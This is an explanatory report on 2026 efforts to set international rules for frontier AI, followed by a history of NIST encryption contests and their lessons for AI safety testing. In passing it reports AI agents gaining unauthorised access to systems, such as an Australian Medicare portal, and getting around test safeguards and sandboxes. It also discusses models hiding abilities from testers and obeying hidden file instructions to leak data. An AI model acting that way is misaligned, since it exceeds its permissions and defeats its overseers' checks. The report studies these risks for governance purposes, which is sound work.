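For example, a model might give the words in a four-word sentence probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 25%. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. If a second model gives every word a probability of 50%, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 2. The lower perplexity means that the second model predicts this sentence more accurately.

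Perplexity is attractive as a common measure because it is a single number, evaluators can calculate it without a human or automatic judge, and it can show small improvements that a saturated benchmark would miss.

Perplexity scores are hard to compare between models because models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a sentence into four tokens, another splits it into eight, and both give the whole sentence a probability of 1/256. The first model's perplexity is 4 and the second's is 2, because 4⁴ and 2⁸ both equal 256. The second model looks twice as good, although both gave the sentence the same probability. Companies could fix this by measuring per letter, but they would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data.

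Even a perfectly standardised perplexity figure would leave out much of what makes a model capable. Companies under a perplexity limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

The most serious objection to a perplexity limit as a safety rule is that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to carry out long tasks, including break-ins, without making it any better at predicting text. The limit might hold back one kind of progress while companies moved their effort to another, and the hospital in the first section would be no safer.

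## The attempts of 2026 to agree on common rules for frontier AI

While the Network worked on tests, presidents and prime ministers argued about who should set the rules for frontier AI. Between June and early December 2026 they issued several declarations, and 29 countries agreed to found a new organisation proposed by China. They created no international rule that a frontier developer must obey.

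### The G7 summit and Altman's forum

On 17 June the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had lunch with 11 technology executives at Évian in France. Five days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had withdrawn both. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said afterwards that nobody had raised the matter "head-on", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

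Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and analyse what models can do and how dangerous they are, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Two weeks later he expanded on the idea in the Financial Times, citing aviation, finance and nuclear energy as examples to follow. The United States would lead the forum, which would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him.

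This condition would give the forum a way to enforce its standards. A country that broke the rules could lose access to the best models, much as an unsafe airline can lose its routes. But the threat works only while the best models are American and nobody else offers a good substitute.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he once chaired (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026)). The Board has no legal power over its members, but finance ministries and central banks sit on it and can act on its advice. Mensch was more suspicious, telling Politico that American companies could become "unassailable" in other countries by owning and enforcing the standards.

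Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, responded to the executives' offer in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026). He thinks the G7 should accept it only if governments and civil society help write the standards and compliance is mandatory. He also wants the standards to cover market behaviour, such as whether companies give other developers access to computing power.

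Wheeler's best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. No treaty backs it, but countries work hard to stay off its blacklist because foreign banks avoid listed countries. His other precedent, the Basel Committee, is weaker. He dates it to after the 2008 crisis, though it was founded more than thirty years earlier, and its members still delay applying its rules. Adding competition policy would also make a deal harder, because the executives had offered common tests, not limits on their market power.

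President Emmanuel Macron of France said the G7 would create a platform where democracies could define standards. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the G7 summit's nine declarations did not mention the group's own Hiroshima reporting framework, relaunched a month earlier.

### Geneva and Shanghai in July

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, while the EU diplomatic service's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* reports more than 170. The Dialogue let governments exchange views, and its current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

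In its first report, a UN panel of 40 experts found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries share the remaining 10% or so, so a safety agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the computing power it needs to cover.

The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise their evidence, but the two people who led the Dialogue's work on safety did make recommendations. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora argue that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They propose that the UN build a common baseline from existing texts, such as the G7's Hiroshima code and ISO's standards. Governments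 could agree on this baseline quickly because many already accept those texts. However, the texts lack the most important part, a shared threshold for dangerous capabilities, which governments would still have to negotiate.

Ten days later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it in 2025, and its headquarters will likely be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation rather than a safety regulator. The same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and evaluation resources.

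### The Call for Control

Smaller countries acted next. On 21 September, the leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had started the initiative. The next day, Stanciuc counted 21 countries (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and the statement remained open to others.

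The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for qualified outside evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

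The word "mandatory" overstates what the signatories agreed to. They ask companies for testing but don't commit to passing laws that would require it. A company could make testing mandatory under its own policy and change that policy later.

The proposed institution would need a lot of groundwork. Suppose governments agreed to meet whenever a model could break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. They would need a common test for that ability, access to unreleased models, a threshold score, and a rule on who must alert the others. So far the Network has made progress only on the test.

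Verification would be harder still. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into, as SiliconANGLE notes. An inspector who tested only the models on sale would miss any that a developer was using internally. To check for such models, a new institution would need access to data centres, most of which are in the United States or China.

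### The Security Council and the White House

France convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI on 23 September, two days after the Call. Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, and the heads of three AI companies briefed the members.

Their proposals overlapped most on incidents. Bengio wanted a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, and Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, along with common tests and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the platform an OpenAI agent had attacked in July, went further than the others and suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation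 on frontier AI* (2026)).

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for a single set of global standards, but the American and Chinese speakers did not support the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models, according to AsiaOne's *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026). Xinhua reported briefings and proposals but no resolution. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Security Council is unlikely to produce binding rules.

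Six days later, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and with OpenAI's president. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories left open the possibility of later laws based on these steps.

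### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a longer text in Paris. The French president's office, the Élysée, published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but most people know it by the Dutch government's title, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, backed by common technical standards. They say it should focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This may be the most useful promise in the text, because outsiders can easily check whether the signatories keep it.

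In the declaration, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Their promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. They will support it only where it is proportionate to the risk, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outside testers one week with a model could keep doing so and still honour the declaration.

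The section on incidents is also cautious. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and quickly sharing information about serious ones, but they recognise only the value of exploring whether a new mechanism would help to do this. The text sets no deadline for reports. It lists verification among the urgent priorities but proposes no method. The Call raised the idea of a new institution, but the Paris signatories rely on national authorities and existing networks.

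| Text | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 countries | None |
| Call for Control, September (first signatories) | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; European Commission | None |
| White House accord, September | United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
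| Paris Declaration, November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

The United States, China and India signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. France, Japan and Britain had not joined the Call when it appeared but signed the Declaration, while the European Commission and Germany signed only the Call. As a result, none of the three authorities in the first section's hospital example (California, New York and the EU's AI Office) backs the Paris Declaration, and the developer in that example would still face three sets of rules.

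Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris, and because all three are American, their signatures partly make up for the missing governments. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

The declaration has no penalties and no procedure for complaints. Three days later Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation on AI, including shared testing practices. Although they are close allies with similar views, they specified in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

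### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the G20 summit will be in Manchester in November 2027.

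*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

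The second and third guardrails could become rules fairly soon, because they resemble duties in the EU, California and New York. The first is partly an unsolved research problem. A government can order a developer to keep its models under control, but nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a very capable model will stay under control. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposals for new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The proposals should show how much of the first guardrail the institute thinks is measurable.

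The G20 has a great advantage over the G7 and the Network because both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either country could block a compact or weaken it until it meant little. Burnham's four guardrails do not include a new international body, which removes one obvious reason for the United States to refuse them.

### The case for agreeing now

Arguing for urgency, Støre said in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would step in if the heads of three arms companies announced that they were losing control of their products. AI executives have now said something similar at the Security Council. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for an international watchdog.

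The UN panel gave a more general reason: governments want evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Common rules also take years to write, as the aviation and banking cases showed, while developers release new frontier models every few months, so a government that waits for the science of AI risk to be settled will be regulating old models.

Early rules may be the wrong ones, which weakens this argument. If governments had fixed a common test in 2024, they might have chosen a benchmark that the best models now pass easily. The danger is smaller for duties such as incident reporting and outside access, which don't depend on any particular test.

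### The American case against new structures

The United States can regulate most frontier developers by itself because they are American. On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. The government then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026).

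No international body could have acted as quickly. A body with Chinese members might also have given China a say over American models, or a chance to learn about them. American allies get the benefits of those models without paying to develop them, which was part of Kratsios's appeal to the Council.

The events of June also show the problem with this approach. One government decided which models the rest of the world could use, "with few rules or transparency", as Fortune put it. The only purpose the order of 2 June gives for the 30 days of access is to identify the models it covers, and the order reduces the American standards agency, NIST, to a consultative role. Allies therefore have to trust American judgements without knowing what the officials tested, much as foreign regulators trusted the FAA over the 737 MAX. The accord with the companies does not fix this, because its auditors report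 to the companies' boards.

The United States objects to shared rules that would limit its developers or its own freedom to act, but not to every international agreement. In June it signed a joint statement with 34 other countries in favour of AI and economic growth.

### China's case for open models

China argues that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and that open models, whose weights anyone can download, make this possible. The export controls of June strengthened this argument, because foreign companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight. Nobody can withdraw an open model that a company already runs on its own computers.

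Some of the American proposals also support Fu Cong's complaint about cliques. Altman's forum would reserve access for countries that follow its rules, and Amodei told the G7 that trade in chips should exclude China, according to The Next Web. A Chinese official could reasonably see such standards as a way to keep China behind.

But the permanence of open models also means that a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous one. Users can also remove the safeguards, a danger that the Paris signatories acknowledged while praising open development. China could address these dangers by agreeing to common tests before a developer publishes any weights. Fu Cong's speech, as AsiaOne reported it, included no such offer. China also has a commercial interest in open models, because its companies make many of the leading ones.

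### Why many governments put capacity first

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues do not separate rich governments from poor ones, but the result fits what developing countries have long asked for. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary also stresses that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI, not just access to it.

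Capacity matters to safety because a country without its own evaluators has to accept what a developer or a foreign institute tells it. Under a common standard, a country that had no access to the models, like Kenya in one of the Network's exercises, would be bound by results it couldn't check. Poorer countries may also need help to detect an AI attack at all, let alone report it within 72 hours.

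Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a trust fund that would pay for poorer countries to take part in the talks, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. The fund would be cheap, but it would not pay for laboratories or trained staff. The Call promises "trusted evaluation" for every region but provides no money for it. Burnham's offer to share the British institute's expertise with other countries is more concrete, though it would leave them dependent on Britain.

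### Whether narrow agreements are within reach

If a broad treaty is out of reach, governments could start with the few dangers they all fear. The GCSP essay that compared AI with early aviation claims that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, similarly wants enough common ground on a few practical matters that "competition does not become recklessness" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

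At the Security Council, Amodei suggested a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as something every country could support. Countries would probably all sign it, but a ban alone would change little, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method and has no inspectors.

It is harder to stop a private group from using a commercial model to make a pathogen. Governments would have to agree on which biological tasks to test, how much help from a model is too much, and what a developer must do when its model gives that much help. The developer of a closed model could block the requests, but the only reliable safeguard for an open model may be to withhold its weights. An effective agreement would therefore restrict some open models, which directly conflicts with China's main diplomatic message. China might still accept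 it, since a pandemic that a Chinese model helped to cause would harm China too, but this would be a much larger concession than signing a ban.

Incident reporting looks more promising. The Call, the Paris Declaration and Burnham's guardrails all include it, and so did the proposals of every expert and executive who briefed the Security Council. Some of the work is already done, because the EU, California and New York have reporting rules that the largest developers must prepare for.

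In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but the government did not learn of this until September. An international version of New York's rule would have required OpenAI to tell Australia within 72 hours of determining that the incident had happened. Australia could then have checked the portal for damage within days instead of months later.

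Governments would still need to agree on a common definition and decide how much to reveal. Even California and the EU disagree about whether the theft of a model's weights counts, as the first section showed. Sharing a full record of an agent's actions, as Delangue proposed, would help defenders everywhere, but it would also show rivals what the agent can do and which weaknesses it used. The United States and China would probably share only a short notice, perhaps over a direct line between officials.

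Such a notice would still be useful. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt warning could stop Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. The arrangement would need no new organisation, so it would not conflict with the limit Kratsios set.

### Whether agreement will take a crisis

Pessimists expect nothing serious until a disaster forces governments to act. The rivalry between the United States and China gives them good reason, because a declaration will not slow down a country that believes winning the race to advanced AI could give it an advantage its rivals could never match. Chatham House explains that both countries see advanced AI this way.

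History only partly supports the pessimists. The collapse of one bank led to the Basel Committee, and the crisis of 2008 led to the Financial Stability Board. But governments signed the Chicago Convention without waiting for a major air disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, was founded in 1957, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both building up their arsenals.

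The events of 2026 are also mixed evidence. The signatories of the Call cite AI systems that got around test safeguards and broke into real systems, so these fairly small incidents helped bring 20 governments together. They did not move the United States towards common rules. When American officials became alarmed about a model in June, they restricted foreign access to it. A much worse incident might lead to more restrictions like this, with each government blocking foreign models and keeping what it knew to itself.

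Even when a crisis brings countries together, they can take years to agree on useful rules. A bank collapse in 1974 prompted the creation of the Basel Committee, whose first capital accord came 14 years later. If an AI disaster struck in 2027, governments could turn at once to the Paris Declaration and the Network's guidance on testing, but they would still have to negotiate the safety thresholds.

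## Encryption standards chosen by public contest

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most of the world's banks, phones and web browsers rely on the same few methods, although no treaty requires this. NIST, the US standards agency, chose several of the most important of these methods through public contests. It published a goal, let anyone in the world enter, gave everyone years to try to break the entries, and paid the winners no money.

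### The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard

In the 1990s the American encryption standard was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which dated from 1977. IBM had designed it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had influenced the design without explaining its reasons. DES keys were also only 56 bits long, which allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another on a machine that cost less than $250,000.

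NIST was already looking for a replacement. It announced the project in January 1997, took comments, and in September issued a formal call for an unclassified, publicly disclosed algorithm. Entries had to work with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Designers had to explain their choices, report any weaknesses they knew of, supply working code and give up royalties if they won. NIST gave security the most weight in judging, but also considered speed, memory use and simplicity.

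NIST accepted 15 of the 21 entries, from designers in about a dozen countries. Every team had a reason to look for faults in the other 14, and any academic who broke a candidate could publish the result. When a team from Deutsche Telekom presented its cipher, Magenta, at the first conference, cryptographers in the audience found an attack before the meeting ended. NIST cut the field to five in August 1999 and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

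Nobody had broken any of the five finalists. The finalist Serpent had a larger safety margin, but Rijndael, the Belgian design that NIST chose, ran fast on hardware from smart cards to servers. Three of the losing finalists came from American companies, so the choice was good evidence that NIST had not rigged the contest. Miles Smid, who was responsible for the project at NIST, describes it as a cooperative effort by government, industry and academia (Smid and Foti, 2021, *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*).

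Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. Federal agencies had to use approved encryption, so their suppliers built AES into products that they also sold elsewhere. ISO and IEC added it to their own encryption standard in 2005. It is also easy to check whether a product follows AES, because there is only one correct output for a given key and message. Laboratories in Ottawa and Tokyo therefore get identical results. The AI safety institutes, by contrast, got different results from one another even on school mathematics questions.

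AES has resisted attack well. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten for a 128-bit key, and cryptographers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Attacks had reached seven rounds by 2000. In July 2026 an Anthropic model made the best attack of one kind 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack also reaches only seven rounds. It requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, far too many to be practical.

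The AES contest missed a weakness to timing attacks. In 2005, Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by measuring how long it took to reply, although NIST had thought that the operation responsible was safe from such attacks. The judges had tested the mathematics much more thoroughly than the ways programmers would implement it. In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein (2024) writes that many people see contests as the safest way to select algorithms, and examines how far they reduce the risks.

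### The post-quantum contest

A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that browsers use to agree on a secret key and to check digital signatures. Nobody is known to have built one, but a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one exists. In December 2016 NIST called for replacements that would run on ordinary computers and resist quantum ones. It opened another contest, for signatures only, in 2022.

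| | AES | Post-quantum | Additional signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal call | September 1997 | December 2016 | September 2022 |
| Entries received | 21 | 82 | 50 |
| Accepted for round one | 15 | 69 | 40 |
| Left in later rounds | 5 | 26, then 15, then 4 | 14, then 9 |
| Result | One standard, 2001 | Three standards, 2024, with more to follow | Eight candidates remain |

NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public channel. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. NIST also picked a third signature scheme, FN-DSA, which was still a draft in August 2026 according to Encryption Consulting (2026). In March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM.

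ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA all depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so one mathematical discovery could weaken all three. SLH-DSA does not depend on lattices, but its signatures are more than 100 times as long as those in common use today. NIST therefore started the signature contest partly to find alternatives that do not depend on structured lattices, the type all three schemes use.

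Two prominent candidates failed in 2022. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was a finalist when Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed he could recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, had reached the fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer, using a theorem from 1997 that nobody had thought to apply to SIKE.

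### What it means to break a candidate

A good signature scheme has a precise security goal. An attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose should still be unable to sign a new one. The designers also estimate roughly how many steps the best attack would take, and breaking the scheme means finding a method that takes far fewer. Anyone can check a practical break by creating a new key pair, giving the attacker only the public key, and testing whether the forged signature is valid.

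HAWK was a candidate in the signature contest. Its designers expected an attack on its smallest version to take about 2^64 steps, but Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that takes about 2^38 steps. At a billion steps per second, that reduces the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn by its team.

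These failures count as successes for the contest because they came before anyone had to rely on the schemes. If NIST had standardised SIKE in 2021, hospitals and banks might have had to replace it a year later. Instead, SIKE's failure mainly hurt its designers, who had spent years on it.

A candidate that survives has not been proved secure, and neither has AES. Confidence in AES comes from the failure of many skilled people to break it, so that confidence should depend on how many have tried and how hard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before Anthropic's model, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. Contest organisers can now get some of the scrutiny they used to wait for by paying to run AI models.

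Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so its success is obvious. The AES attack would take too long to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### What secrecy cost

NIST has also approved methods without a contest, and one of them, Dual_EC, contained a backdoor. Dual_EC generated random numbers, which computers need to create keys. NIST included it in a standard in 2006 at the NSA's urging. The standard fixed two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, without explaining how they were chosen.

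At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It computes s × Q to produce its output and s × P to produce its next secret number. Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d such that P = d × Q. Then

s × P = d × (s × Q).

That person can work back from the output to s × Q, multiply by d, and learn the generator's next secret number. They can then predict everything it produces, including other people's keys. The generator drops a few bits from each output, but the attacker can guess them.

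Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out publicly in 2007, but NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard until 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness. Outside experts who reviewed the episode for NIST blamed "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses", which Bernstein quotes at the start of his survey. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that intruders had exploited the same weakness by replacing a Dual_EC point in its firewalls with one of their own, which let them read supposedly private traffic.

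Dual_EC made people more suspicious of other NSA work, including a set of elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000. Websites use one of them, P-256, to prove their identity. For each curve, the NSA had supplied a "seed", a long number that a public procedure scrambles to produce the curve's parameters. The scrambling stops anyone from choosing a curve directly, but somebody who knew of a secret weakness could have tried seeds until one gave a weak curve. The NSA never explained where its seeds came from. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that Dual_EC gave cryptographers good reason to worry.

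According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the usual story was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds for the ECDSA curves from a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In October 2026 an Anthropic model found that the seeds actually came from a standard random number generator started from the computer's clock. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

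In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result and explained why it makes a backdoor so unlikely. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have used any second in 1997 or 1998, and picked any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, it would have had only about a billion (2^30) curves to choose from. An earlier theory had assumed 2^70. If one curve in a trillion has a secret weakness, a search of 2^70 seeds would find about a billion weak curves, while a search of 2^30 would have about one chance in a thousand of finding any.

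The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda's estimate already makes a generous allowance for this.

The NSA had apparently made the curves honestly, and publishing a few lines of code in 2000 could have prevented most of the suspicion. Valsorda says that few practitioners were seriously worried, but that the speculation still harmed confidence in sound systems. Distrust also reduced the NSA's influence abroad. In 2018 a joint ISO and IEC committee declined to adopt two of the NSA's newer ciphers, Simon and Speck, after experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, among others, objected.

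### When attackers keep quiet

A curve that was chosen honestly can still be mathematically weak. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which methods were affected or how the attacks worked. The American government had already said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to post-quantum encryption faster, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

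In March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) notes that Chrome's announcement does not mention the discoveries. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether P-256 is among the weakened methods.

The two companies say the post-quantum standards are unaffected. In their statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they argue that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Here, however, the public also has to trust the attackers, who have a good reason for secrecy. Billions of people use the systems, and a published attack could reach criminals before the replacements are ready. The conflict between secrecy and public trust hardly arises during a contest, because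 nobody is using the candidates yet.

Five days earlier Anthropic had published a different result in full. Its models had found a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In theory the attack beats every known method once keys are large enough, but it is impractical against the keys people use. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of either standard, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). Anthropic released proofs that a computer can check, which spares reviewers much of the work that the AES attack required.

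*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the independent cryptographers' group CIRG, recommends continuing the switch to the new standards. The group expects somebody to improve the attack, and urges NIST and other bodies to standardise more schemes with different mathematical foundations, even if they are less efficient. If a contest produces only one winner, everyone who relies on it is exposed to the same discovery.

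### What entrants gained without a purse

NIST offered no prize money, unlike DARPA, whose contests for driverless cars offered millions of dollars. In the first section's formula, the purse was zero, but winning was still worth a great deal because billions of people would use the winning design. Daemen and Rijmen became famous in their field, and Daemen later helped design the winner of another NIST contest. Companies that entered could show customers how good their cryptographers were.

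Attackers also gained from the contest. A researcher who breaks a well-known candidate can publish a paper that the whole field will read, and a break takes only one good idea. This incentive may be the cleverest part of the system, because NIST could never have afforded to hire all those researchers. Universities, companies and research grants paid their salaries, so push funding supported much of the work. A contest on a subject with few established researchers could not count on such funding.

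### Where governments still went their own way

China has its own algorithms, including SM2 for signatures and SM4 for encrypting data, and its rules require approved cryptography in many important systems. It did not choose SM4 through an open international contest, but ISO and IEC added it in 2021 to the standard that contains AES. The international standard therefore offers a choice of ciphers, and a foreign company that sells to Chinese banks or government offices may have to support both AES and SM4.

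The same split is appearing in post-quantum encryption. South Korea completed its own contest in January 2025, and China invited proposals for new algorithms the following month. A government that fears American spying has reason to want a method its own experts designed, however open NIST's process was.

Some of this divergence is useful because it keeps work going on alternatives in case the structured lattices in NIST's main standards ever fail. Germany's cybersecurity agency, for example, recommended FrodoKEM, a lattice scheme that NIST had passed over largely because it was slower. FrodoKEM uses unstructured lattices, and Anthropic's other November results strengthened the case for that type.

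### Which AI safety problems come close

Few goals in AI safety can be defined as exactly as the security of a signature scheme, but some could be stated almost as clearly. One is keeping an agent inside a sealed test environment. An organiser can put a secret code outside the environment, and if the agent reports the code, the barrier has failed. This would be useful to test after the escapes of 2026. Another is protecting a model's weights from theft, and anyone who produces a copy of the weights has proved that the protection failed. A third is stopping an agent from obeying instructions hidden in a file that tell it to send private data to a stranger. The agent's records show whether the data left.

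Safeguards against harmful requests are harder to judge in a contest. Attackers can show that a trick works by repeating it, but people disagree about which answers are dangerous, as the AI safety institutes' graders did. An organiser could avoid this dispute by giving the model a harmless password to keep secret. But a safeguard that protects a password might still fail to protect knowledge about pathogens, which a model can reveal in small pieces that look innocent.

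The AI safety problems least like encryption include whether a very capable model will stay under human control and whether it is hiding an ability from its testers. Nobody has a definition of control that a referee could apply to every case. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which a cipher cannot do. If many attackers fail to make a model misbehave, the result may show only that it behaves well during tests.

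The contests' length is another difficulty. AES took nearly five years from announcement to standard, and the first post-quantum standards took almost eight from the formal call. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a contest ended. The entries would therefore have to be methods that developers can apply to successive models, such as a design for a sealed environment, and someone would have to retest each winner on every new generation.

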